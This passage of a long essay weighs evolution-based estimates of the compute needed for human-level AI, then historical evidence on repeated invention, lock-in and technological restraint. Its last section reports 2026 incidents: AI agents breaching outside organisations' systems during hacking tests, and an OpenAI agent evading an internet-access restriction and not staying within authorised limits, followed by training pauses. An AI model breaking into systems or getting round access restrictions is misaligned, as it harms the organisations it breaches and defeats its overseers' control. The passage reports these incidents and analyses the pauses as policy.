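The second version, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, relies on computing power rather than on engineers' ability. A genetic algorithm is a program that tests many variants of a design and makes the next generation from altered copies of the best ones. If intelligence was not hard to evolve, and if computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the relevant part of evolution, engineers could produce intelligence by running such a program, without understanding how intelligence works.

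An attempt to evolve AI could skip much of what evolution did. Computers run on electricity, for example, so nobody has to reinvent the chemistry that powers cells. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count only the evolution of nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. (Baum thinks some earlier developments also mattered, such as the way genomes are organised.) Shulman and Bostrom count neurons instead of animals because testing the variants usually takes more computation than any other part of a genetic algorithm. To test a brain, the program would have to simulate it as it develops and learns.

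There are about 10¹⁹ insects alive today. Shulman and Bostrom assume each has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does. This estimate is deliberately high, since many small insects may have only a few thousand. That makes 10²⁴ neurons, which they multiply by ten to include all other animals. Humans before farming hardly affect the total, since there were fewer than ten million of them, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons altogether.

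The computing power needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much detail the simulation must capture. Models that treat groups of neurons as units may need only 1 to 10 floating-point operations per second (FLOPS) per neuron. A very simple model of a single neuron needs about 1,000 FLOPS, and the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which realistically reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour, needs 1.2 million. Dividing each neuron into many compartments raises the requirement to as much as about 10¹⁰ FLOPS.

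To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the simulation must run a billion times faster than life:

10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × (1 to 10¹⁰ FLOPS per neuron) = 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS

The range printed in the paper is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The high end agrees with the inputs, but the low end is a thousand times too small. It would require simulating each neuron with a thousandth of an operation per second. Shulman and Bostrom may have double-counted the reduction in computation from using the most abstract models.

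The correction strengthens Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that a century of growth in computing power would not be enough. The most powerful supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that pace, the most powerful supercomputers would reach about 10³¹ FLOPS in a century, almost exactly the printed low end. With the low end corrected to 10³⁴, they would take about 120 years to reach it and nearly 190 to reach the high end.

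The compute used to train an AI system is measured as a total number of operations, or FLOP, so the simulation's rate must be converted to a total before the two can be compared. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the year-long simulation would take roughly 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. The total would be the same if the simulation ran at a tenth of the speed for ten years.

For comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, a language model released in 2025. Developers may have used more for the stronger models released since, but they seldom publish the figures. Even a training run a hundred times larger would hardly change the comparison.

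| Model of a neuron | Total to repeat a billion years of evolution | Multiple of the Grok 4 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Most abstract, 1 FLOPS | 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP | About 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Very simple, 1,000 FLOPS | 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP | About 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 1.2 million FLOPS | 4 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP | About 8 × 10²⁰ |
| Most detailed, 10¹⁰ FLOPS | 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP | About 6 × 10²⁴ |

### How much an engineer could save

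An engineer could select for intelligence directly, using a graded series of tests, and so would not have to be as wasteful as nature. Natural selection has no such target and often works against intelligence, because a better brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. Animals that usually die young gain little from being able to learn. Much of the selection on Earth has gone into unrelated contests, such as those between parasites and immune systems, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Evolution can also get stuck with a design that a human would see how to improve.

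Shulman and Bostrom think these savings could amount to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and know of no good way to choose between these figures. To fit the simulation into a training run the size of Grok 4's, engineers would need to save roughly 15 to 25 orders of magnitude, so the possible savings range from far too little to enough. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the argument from evolutionary algorithms can succeed, and without a better estimate of the savings, it offers little help in predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

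The simulated animals also need an environment. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, argues that counting neurons alone could underestimate the computation required by many orders of magnitude, because brains evolved in a complex world that would also have to be simulated. If the simulation had to be accurate down to the smallest particles, no conceivable computer could run it. Using robots in the real world would avoid the need to simulate an environment, but they couldn't run faster than real time, so Shulman and Bostrom think the important stages might take millions of years.

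They also doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would closely copy nature. In the replies to *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter suggests that the AI might play fairly simple games for an enormously long time. If simulating the neurons takes 10²⁵ FLOP per simulated second, using the same amount for the environment would allow about 20 billion operations per simulated second for every square metre of the Earth's surface. That would be enough for a detailed game world, but not for anything close to real chemistry. The objection is therefore serious only if intelligence needs much more physical detail than that.

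### Cotra's evolution anchor

The best-known use of such an estimate is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), a report written for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. Cotra tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI, one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used six biological comparisons, or anchors. Three combine the computing power of a human brain with assumptions about how much training a neural network of that size needs. Another uses the size of the genome, and the other two use the computation in one human lifetime and in the whole evolution of animal brains.

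For the evolution anchor, Cotra takes the period since the first neurons as about 600 million years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. She assumes that the typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode (a tiny worm), that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time, and that each nervous system performed 10,000 operations per second:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOPS = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Cotra puts a human brain at 10¹⁵ FLOPS, so today's seven or eight billion humans would add nearly as much computation per second as the nematodes. But there were far fewer people, or none, for nearly all of that time.

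Her total is close to the low end of the corrected range from Shulman and Bostrom, mainly because she also assumes that neurons take little compute to simulate. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so 10,000 FLOPS per nematode is about 33 FLOPS per neuron. If evolution could be repeated only with the realistic Hodgkin-Huxley model, simulating the same worms would take about 40,000 times as much compute.

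The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, provides a rough physical check. The Earth radiates about 10¹⁷ watts, enough to erase roughly 10⁴⁵ bits a year, or 10⁵⁴ in a billion years. *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, starts from a higher figure, 10⁴⁷ bits a year, which seems to be a mistake. After allowing for the small share of the energy that evolution was responsible for and for the inefficiency of brains, the post arrives at 10⁴⁵ FLOP as a safe limit for all of evolution. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) refines this kind of estimate and gets about 1.8 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP.

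Cotra doubted that evolution was the best anchor. She thought researchers could easily improve on it, for example by using smaller populations or clearer signals of fitness, but she left her estimate centred on 10⁴¹ to make up for things she had not counted, such as the evolution of cells that came before neurons and the computation needed to simulate the DNA of very simple ancestors. Epoch AI notes that she gave the six anchors a combined weight of 90% and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them, including the evolution anchor, were too low.

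### How selection effects could raise the anchor

The evolution anchor is an estimate of the computation on one planet where evolution produced human-level intelligence. If evolution usually fails to do so, repeating it successfully would take many attempts. *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* proposes dividing the anchor by the chance of success. If one planet in a thousand gets from the first neurons to human-level intelligence, 10⁴¹ FLOP becomes 10⁴⁴. If the success rate is one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, as under Shulman and Bostrom's Hard Intelligence, it could become 10¹⁰⁴¹.

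One commenter objects that a thousand attempts are much less useful than one search a thousand times as long, because the longer search can build on what it has found. The post's author agrees that multiplying by a thousand is too pessimistic, but replies that the number of failed planets could be arbitrarily large, so even a much smaller correction could ruin the estimate. Another commenter asks whether evolution was as likely to have been unlucky as lucky, in which case the errors might cancel out. The errors don't cancel, because nobody exists to make the estimate on planets where evolution was unlucky enough to fail.

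Someone who accepts SIA can largely ignore the problem, because SIA heavily favours hypotheses on which intelligence evolves reasonably often. Everyone else has to ask where the luck could have been. Luck before the first neurons doesn't affect this estimate, because the simulation would start with neurons already in place. The abilities of crows and octopuses are evidence against extreme luck between the first nervous systems and brains like theirs. The main remaining possibilities are luck in the steps from such brains to ours and a hidden advantage in the nervous system that crows, octopuses and humans all inherited.

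The timing evidence allows one hard step between apes and humans, although the post suggests that Hanson's model also rules this out because the change was so quick. The wait for that step could have begun much earlier, when animals first had brains that could have led to ours, and ended in the human line. The animal evidence doesn't exclude this, so it can't put a firm upper limit on the anchor.

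The correction also applies only to engineers who repeat evolution blindly, because those who copy a feature of the brain don't have to repeat evolution's failed attempts on all the planets where that feature never evolved.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks estimates like Cotra's are irrelevant to the date of human-level AI, because engineers will use computation completely differently from evolution. He points out that the brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. That comparison is obviously useless because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks comparing computation looks more reasonable only because we know so little about how brains, or future AI systems, use it.

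Gradient descent, the method engineers use to train modern AI systems, shows how large the difference can be. These systems are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each number would affect the network's error, then adjusts all the numbers together to reduce it. Finding those effects by trial and error would take about one test per number, or a billion tests for a network with a billion numbers. The usual method finds them all with about three times the computation needed to run the network once. Natural selection has no comparable way to identify which genes contributed to an animal's death.

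Yudkowsky doesn't claim to have foreseen that this particular method would succeed. In his account, someone estimated around 2006 that evolution had used about 10⁴³ operations, and he thought at the time that the figure was absurdly high as a guide to AI. The estimate was appealing because it required no idea of how to design a mind. But since knowledge tends to accumulate, people would probably find a method that needed less computation, even though nobody could say what it would be. An estimate based on repeating evolution was therefore much more likely to be too high than too low.

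Yudkowsky thinks the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing power AI needs at each level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to plot on a graph. Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach 10 trillion operations per second, his estimate of the human brain's computing power, by about 2010. They had passed that mark by 2002, but human-level AI didn't arrive with them. Yudkowsky accepts that engineers will eventually succeed, because people keep working on the problem and brains prove that it can be solved. He therefore accepts the evolutionary argument as support for the claim that human-level AI will arrive, but not for any particular date.

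A commenter on the LessWrong post defends Cotra by arguing that an upper limit is useful even if nobody expects to reach it, and adds that the evolution anchor was never her central estimate. But the anchor can serve as an upper limit only if selection effects are small and simulating the world takes little enough computation. It does show that, under those conditions, a known process could produce human-level intelligence with a finite amount of computation. That counts against the view that AI needs some ingredient no computer could provide.

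Cotra's general approach has held up better than Yudkowsky expected, though her dates have held up less well. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her headline forecast as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50% by 2052. The blog's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that AI did improve mainly through more computation and steadily better methods, without the complete change of approach that Yudkowsky thought likely. But better methods were cutting the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year, while Cotra, who had studied this part of her model least, had assumed an improvement of roughly 30%.

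The error supports one of Yudkowsky's criticisms. He had argued that Cotra's assumptions understated the importance of new ideas, since they implied that researchers using methods from before 2017 could have matched GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with only about twice the computation. He had also expected AI sooner than Cotra's median date, because either current methods would succeed quickly or researchers would find a new approach first. According to the review, this reasoning was basically right, and current methods did succeed quickly.

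### What the systems of 2026 show

By 2026 AI systems could do most tasks that take a person seconds and many that take hours, according to the review, which relies on measurements by the testing organisation METR. Engineers achieved this with far less computation than evolution used, since Cotra's estimate for evolution, 10⁴¹ FLOP, is about 200 trillion times the estimate for Grok 4. The computation used in training runs has recently grown 3.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI figures cited in the review. At that rate, training runs would take another 26 years to reach Cotra's estimate, and no company could afford to keep increasing its spending for that long at the pace that has supported this growth.

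For her lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplies 10¹⁵ FLOPS by a billion seconds, about 32 years, and gets 10²⁴ FLOP for a person growing up. Training Grok 4 took around 500 times as much computation. Cotra also calculates that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on as much text as a person could read in about a hundred lifetimes. Children may need less partly because evolution has prepared them to learn, for instance by making it easy for them to recognise faces or pick up grammar. The lifetime anchor leaves out the computation behind that preparation, which is counted in the evolution anchor.

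These systems are good evidence for part of the argument from problem difficulty. Engineers have found that many abilities once limited to humans are not extremely difficult to build. This weakens one reason for believing in Hard Intelligence, namely that workable designs for such abilities are extraordinarily rare. The selection effect that complicates inferences from our own evolution does not apply to this evidence, because researchers could have failed and would still have been here to record the failure.

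But it doesn't follow that human-level intelligence was easy to evolve. Engineers trained these systems largely on text written by people, which contains the results of thousands of years of language, culture and science. A language model learns arithmetic and chemistry from explanations that humans already worked out. Evolution had to produce the first speakers, who had nobody to imitate. The engineers were also products of evolution, and they borrowed the idea of a neural network from the brain.

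Engineers also did not face the obstacles that may have made intelligence rare in nature. AI systems don't need oxygen-rich air or complex cells, and a half-finished one doesn't have to feed itself or raise young. If human-level intelligence is rare in nature because those conditions are rare, or because its early stages seldom helped animals survive, engineers could still build it quickly.

AI engineers' success so far may be only weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Suppose they had an 80% chance of getting this far if it does, and a 40% chance if it doesn't. Their success would then only double the odds that intelligence evolves easily. If the two chances were equal, it would not change the odds at all.

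A system that learned without human examples would be more informative. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned to play chess and Go better than any person by playing against itself, knowing only the rules. But its designers chose the games, the learning method and the definition of winning. A better test would be to simulate many populations that start with simple nervous systems, have no human text to learn from, and are rewarded for survival instead of intelligence. If most of them developed open-ended language, that would be good evidence that minds like ours evolve easily once animals have neurons.

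## Repeated invention, lock-in and choice in the history of technology

Biologists have only one history of life to study, but historians of technology have thousands of inventions, many of them made more than once. When two inventors or societies start in similar conditions, historians can see whether they arrive at the same thing, which makes each case a small natural replay. These replays help test technological determinism, the view that technologies arrive in a roughly fixed order whatever individuals or societies choose. If that view is right, independent invention of the same thing should be common, and societies that never met should have developed much the same technologies in much the same order.

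### Lists of simultaneous inventions

The American sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) made the best-known collection of repeated inventions and discoveries. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* lists 148 that two or more people made independently at about the same time. According to *Progression of the Inevitable*, they found these by searching scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks. It gives the example of two scientists who separately predicted the planet Neptune in 1846. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions exist and doesn't depend on any one inventor, though nobody can know it in advance.

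In *Social Change* (1924), the psychologist Floyd Allport summarised Ogburn's wider reasoning. Human skeletons have hardly changed since the last ice age, while technology has changed enormously, so Ogburn thought the change in technology must come from the growing stock of materials and ideas that inventors can draw on.

In the 1960s the sociologist Robert Merton extended the argument with more than 260 cases. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* suggests that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are working on the problem. He thought discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining. A scientist who sees a rival's result in print usually drops their own work on it. As a result, many repeat discoveries are never recorded.

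Merton also responded to people who credit progress to geniuses. He found that about thirty other scientists had, between them, also made at least 32 of the physicist Lord Kelvin's discoveries. On this view, a genius does the work of many ordinary scientists, and without Kelvin, physicists would have reached the same results, but later and in a different order.

The psychologist Dean Simonton reanalysed Ogburn and Thomas's list and found that inventors were close to interchangeable, as Kelly (2010) reports. But if discoveries are repeated by chance, many possible discoveries would also go unmade, which weakens the case for inevitability. Merton counted 179 discoveries made twice and 51 made three times. Suppose every possible discovery has the same expected number of independent discoverers, *m*, and each would-be discoverer succeeds or fails by chance. The ratio of doubles to triples should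 then be 3/*m*, so *m* is about 0.85. The chance that nobody makes a particular discovery is e^(−0.85), or about 43%.

That figure is rough and probably too high, because publication stops later attempts that might have succeeded. Still, a list of repeated inventions can't show that every possible invention was bound to appear, because it leaves out discoveries that nobody made. The evolution of intelligence presents a similar problem, since planets without intelligence have nobody to study them.

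### How often inventors duplicate one another

Measuring how common repeated invention is requires counting the inventions that nobody repeated as well. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result they were currently pursuing, which suggests a risk of being beaten of about 2.5% over a whole project. Structural biologists deposit their models of proteins in a shared database before publication, so Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein could check how often two teams had independently worked on the same protein. They found this for 2.9% of proteins. Disputes at the American patent office suggest a rate of only about 0.02% for patents.

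The rate is far higher for famous inventions. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, the writer Brian Potter examined about 190 important inventions made between 1800 and 1970. For 105 of them, he found at least one other plausible effort, counting written descriptions of a mechanism that could have worked. For 72, or 38%, more than one effort succeeded or nearly did. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. The legal scholar Mark Lemley claims in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that almost all significant new technologies have two or more near-simultaneous inventors, a much higher share than Potter found.

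Potter and Clancy probably get different rates because important problems attract more people. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy estimates how long a lost discovery would stay lost if somebody else had a constant chance of making it each year. The table adds a very obscure discovery and a longer period to his figures.

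| Yearly chance that someone else makes the discovery | Still missing after 20 years | Still missing after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% |
| 2% | 67% | 13% |
| 3% | 54% | 5% |
| 10% | 12% | Less than 0.01% |

Clancy considers 10% plausible for ideas that people can see will matter. If so, losing an inventor would usually delay a major technology by years or decades without preventing it. He worries more about ideas whose importance nobody recognises until afterwards, since few people look for them. Potter replies that his list includes some of these, such as electrical induction, and still shows many repeats. He admits that this is weak evidence, because he didn't separate the two kinds.

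Another way to test determinism is to ask how soon inventions appear after they become possible. Potter has since used Claude, an AI model, to estimate the earliest feasible date of many inventions, and Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that most could not have come much earlier than they did. Aeroplanes needed a light, powerful engine, which became available around 1880, and the Wright brothers were only about fifteen years late in 1903. General anaesthesia, reinforced concrete and the stethoscope, which was first made in 1816 from a rolled-up tube of paper, came very long after they became feasible.

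These estimates depend on an AI model's judgment of what earlier engineers could have done, and Potter could apply the method only to inventions that people eventually made. The estimates support a modest form of determinism, in which an invention becomes possible once its necessary parts exist and usually follows within a few decades, but occasionally takes centuries.

### Shared knowledge and true independence

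Some apparent repeats are copies. Thomas Hancock developed a process for hardening rubber in England after studying a sample of the rubber that Charles Goodyear had already hardened in America. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, using a design its spies had obtained. Potter tried to leave out such cases, though he often had to rely on historians' opinions about what each inventor knew.

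Inventors who have never heard of each other can also share knowledge and tools. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could extract aluminium by dissolving aluminium oxide in a molten mineral called cryolite and passing an electric current through it. Both had learned the same chemistry and could use the generators that had recently made large currents affordable. This is strong evidence that the process would be invented again if history were replayed from about 1880, but it is almost no evidence about a replay from 1500, because the chemistry and the generators would have to be developed first.

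Wars provide a partial test of what happens when communities stop sharing knowledge. After the First World War broke out, scientists' citations of work from the enemy side fell by 85%. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared the titles of papers from the two sides and found that the papers' subjects grew less alike each year until the fighting stopped. Mathematicians in the Soviet Union and the United States also drifted apart during the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on similar problems.

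These separations were too short and incomplete to show whether one side would eventually have repeated the other's work. But they suggest that much of the agreement between inventors comes from reading the same papers and facing the same problems.

### Farming, writing and the wheel

The peoples of the Americas and Eurasia provide a much cleaner comparison, since they had almost no contact between the last ice age and 1492. The table shows where three basic technologies probably began and where people did without them.

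| Technology | Probable independent origins | Places without it before outside contact |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | South-west Asia, China, New Guinea, Mexico, the Andes and eastern North America, among others | Most of Australia |
| Writing | Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica, and perhaps Egypt | The Andes, Australia and many other regions |
| Wheeled transport | Western Eurasia, possibly only once | The Americas and Australia |

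Farming is the best case for inevitability. Modern humans lived for well over 200,000 years without it, then began to farm in several unconnected regions within about 8,000 years. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger (2001) argued that the ice-age climate was too dry and changeable for farming, and that the air held too little carbon dioxide for crops to grow well. If they are right, a change in climate explains why farming began when it did, much as a rise in oxygen might explain when large animals appeared. It would also mean that, after the change, farming became likely wherever suitable plants grew.

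Writing was invented independently less often, and the Inca ran an empire of perhaps ten million people without it, keeping records on knotted cords. Administrators in a large state need records, so some form of record-keeping may be close to inevitable, though not necessarily writing.

The wheel is the hardest case for determinists. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on small clay figures but never built carts, even though the Maya had paved roads, one of them over sixty miles long. Many historians blame the lack of animals that could pull a cart. Luke Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that people could have pushed handcarts or wheelbarrows, and that the Inca loaded goods onto llamas but never used them to pull anything. His argument is stronger for the flat roads of the Maya than for the steep, stepped roads of the Andes. Europeans already had carts, yet they seem to have gone without wheelbarrows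 until about 1200, roughly a thousand years after the Chinese began using them. So a simple, useful device can go unused for centuries after people are able to make it.

All of these comparisons start with *Homo sapiens*. The first Americans brought language, fire, stone tools and skilled hands with them, so later similarities with Eurasia can't show what another intelligent species would have built.

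### How an early lead can last

Even if people were bound to build some kind of typewriter, the arrangement of its keys could depend on small early events. The economist Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example of path dependence in 1985. Christopher Sholes and his partners settled on roughly that layout in the 1870s, for a machine whose metal arms tended to jam. Later machines didn't have this problem, but typists had already learned QWERTY, so employers bought QWERTY machines, which gave new typists a reason to learn it too. In 1936 August Dvorak patented a layout that he claimed was much faster. David cited US Navy experiments in which the extra speed repaid the cost of retraining a typist within ten days.

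Brian Arthur (1989), another economist, showed how one design can win under increasing returns, when a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all customers value design A at 12 and design B at 8, while the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each purchase of a design adds 0.5 to its value for later buyers. The two kinds of customer arrive in random order, and at first they all buy the design that suits them.

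Once A is five buyers ahead, its lead is worth 2.5 points. That is more than the 2 points by which B suits the second group better, so everybody buys A from then on. B needs a lead of nine to win over the first group. The gap changes by one with every purchase, and one of the two leads must eventually occur. A reaches its lead first with probability 9/14, or 64%. B wins the other 36% of the time, even though customers would be better off on average if everyone used A.

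The Pólya urn, a random process that the mathematician George Pólya helped to introduce, illustrates the same point without modelling customers. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. After *n* draws the urn always holds *n* + 2 balls, but anywhere from 1 to *n* + 1 of them could be red.

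After two draws, for example, the chance of drawing red both times is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance of blue both times is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. In general, any particular sequence with *r* red draws has probability *r*!(*n* − *r*)!/(*n* + 1)!, and there are *n*!/(*r*!(*n* − *r*)!) such sequences. The chance of *r* red draws is the product of the two, which is 1/(*n* + 1) whatever *r* is. After 100 draws, the urn always holds 102 balls, but it is as likely to hold one red ball as 51 or 101.

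In each run the share of red gradually settles, and early draws matter most. If the first ball is red, red ends up with the larger share in 75% of runs. If the colours are level after 100 draws and the next ball is red, red ends up with the larger share in only 54%. A forecaster could therefore predict the total number of balls exactly without knowing which colour would lead. Likewise, someone might correctly predict how much computing power AI developers will use without knowing which designs will win.

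Both colours usually keep a substantial share of the urn, so it doesn't lock in completely. One colour would take over if the feedback were stronger. For example, if the chance of drawing a colour rose with the square of the number of its balls, every draw after some point would be the same colour. QWERTY's dominance in English-speaking countries looks more like this second process.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this story in their paper *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy's experiments were badly designed and that Dvorak had probably been involved in them. In a more careful government study from 1956, ten typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on Dvorak's layout. With further practice they improved less than typists who had stayed with QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis argued more generally that when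 a rival design is much better, somebody can profit by helping people switch.

Their objection greatly weakens the claim that history left typists with a bad keyboard, but it doesn't explain why the keyboard begins with Q, W and E. French and German typists each use a different layout, and people type well on all three. Accidents probably settle such choices when the alternatives are about equally good, and have less influence when one is much better. A forecaster can therefore be more confident that AI will have a very valuable ability than about which design it will use, unless one design is clearly better.

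### The Mechanize essay and its critics

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) apply technological determinism to AI in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a company whose goal is to automate the whole economy. They argue that physical limits and economic incentives have already largely fixed the future, so whatever people choose now, they will end up with much the same inventions, made in a similar order and by similar methods. In their view, bans and other barriers can only delay this outcome.

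They first claim that people discover, rather than design, the "tech tree", the network of inventions that depend on earlier ones. They cite Hall and Héroult, the telephone and the jet engine as examples of repeated invention, then compare the Aztecs with the Spanish, who both had irrigation, street grids, the concept of zero, currency and professional armies. They estimate that enough computing power for a model like GPT-4 became available in about 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

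Drago agrees that inventions need earlier ones, but he thinks societies at the same stage can choose which to develop next. For instance, tools for attacking computers need not come before tools for defending them. His examples include the Mesoamerican wheel, Roman concrete, which was lost for nearly two thousand years, and an ancient Greek astronomical calculator that nobody matched until at least the fourteenth century. Societies in large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never invented the state.

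The evidence on order and form fits Drago's position better. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the technologies that separate civilisations developed, but a civilisation can know about the wheel without using it to transport goods. GPT-4 came soon after developers had enough computing power, and several rivals had comparable models about a year after its release. But those rivals had read the same research, bought similar chips and hired from the same pool of people, so they resemble Hall and Héroult more than the Aztecs and the Spanish.

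The second claim is that people can restrain a technology only when it has good substitutes. Countries can do without nuclear power because they can burn coal or gas, but nothing replaces nuclear weapons, so several states built them. Drago replies that governments subsidised renewable energy while it was still too expensive to compete, and it can now match fossil fuels on cost. He also argues that the claim is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say any technology people gave up must not have been decisive.

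That criticism is fair as the essay stands. Barnett and colleagues could answer it by naming in advance some technologies that offer quick, overwhelming advantages, and dates by which somebody will have built them. Drago's example doesn't refute them, because investors and governments steered towards a substitute for fossil fuels, which is where Barnett and colleagues expect steering to work.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that the essay ignores the possibility that humanity may become better at acting together. A civilisation that could coordinate could choose which technologies to develop and in what order. This is a good objection to treating past failures as a law, but Kulveit concedes that humanity is not very coordinated now, and a forecaster would need evidence that this will change in time.

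Third, Barnett and colleagues claim that full automation is inevitable. If cleaners get better vacuums, each room still needs a person, while a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Companies and countries that replaced their workers would therefore outcompete those that only assisted them. Drago thinks AI that assists people could remain competitive for a long time. It would have more individual customers, so its makers could improve it faster, and people would pay a great deal for tools that kept them employed. He warns that such tools would have to arrive in time, because people who have already lost their jobs can't buy them.

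Drago adds that people who believed in inevitability would have no reason to recruit, yet the essay ends by advertising jobs. This argument fails, because an outcome can be inevitable if somebody will always be willing to work towards it. A company that believes the outcome is inevitable may also recruit to reach it sooner or to profit from it. Both sides have commercial reasons for their views, since Drago co-founded a company that builds AI for individual users.

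The fourth claim is that full automation is desirable because it would bring abundance and new medicine. Drago points out that Barnett earlier put the chance of human wages falling below subsistence level within 20 years at one in three. Barnett and colleagues reply elsewhere that redistribution would support people who couldn't earn enough. Even if they are right that full automation is inevitable, whether it is desirable still matters to anyone who can speed it up or slow it down.

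*Water Above the Ocean*, by a self-described technological determinist, develops this point in reply to Barnett and colleagues, who compare humanity to a stream that must reach the valley floor. The essay argues that water can stay in lakes and glaciers for a very long time, and that the route it takes can matter as much as where it ends up. The essayist thinks Britain was always going to lose control of its colonies, but Canada became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's partition displaced millions of people.

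### Restraint that held and restraint that failed

Human cloning is the clearest case of restraint, and Barnett and colleagues accept it as an apparent counterexample. After Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many countries banned human cloning. Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018, so the method can work in primates, but nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Barnett and colleagues answer that a clone would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so a single generation without one proves little. They are right that the incentive is weak, but a delay of one generation would be long enough to make most predictions about AI wrong.

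Attempts to restrain the spread of encryption failed. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption by classifying it as a munition, and promoted the Clipper Chip, a device that would have let officials read encrypted messages. The policy collapsed within about five years because programmers could write the software anywhere and copy it over the internet for almost nothing, and every restriction on American companies helped their foreign competitors.

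Nuclear weapons fall between these cases. No treaty prevented their development, but only nine countries have them. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. The number of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the 1980s to roughly 12,000. Bomb fuel is difficult to make, and inspectors can look for the plants that make it.

Advanced AI shares features with all three. Training the strongest models takes enormous data centres, which are easier to find than a programmer with a laptop. But anyone who obtains the file of a trained model can copy it as easily as encryption software. The potential rewards of AI would also come much sooner than those of cloning, so a ban on AI would have to withstand far more pressure.

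### The pauses of 2026

Events at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 provide a limited test of whether developers can change AI's timetable. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI 2026) reports that the company then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations in separate tests. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

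On 20 September an OpenAI agent evaded a restriction on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and operation involving tools for its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, the company would resume training only when it was confident it had better safeguards, so the length of the pause was still open in early October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

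These decisions changed release dates, and GPT-6.1 Astra may never reach the public in its present form. But the first pauses could have delayed the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, by weeks at most, because OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September. The September pause also didn't stop other developers. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon eight days later.

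The pauses can't show whether anyone could prevent advanced AI, because both companies only wanted to make their systems safer and then carry on. A test of prevention would require every capable developer to stop for much longer than a few months, and some way to detect any that didn't.

Biologists took a similar step in 1974, when leading researchers asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Most complied. After a conference at Asilomar in California the next year, the work resumed under safety rules, and by 1982 American doctors could prescribe insulin made by genetically engineered bacteria. The pause delayed the field relatively little but changed how laboratories did the work. The biologists of 1974 had few commercial rivals, whereas an AI company that stops alone can lose its customers to competitors within weeks.

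## How far AI capabilities can be predicted

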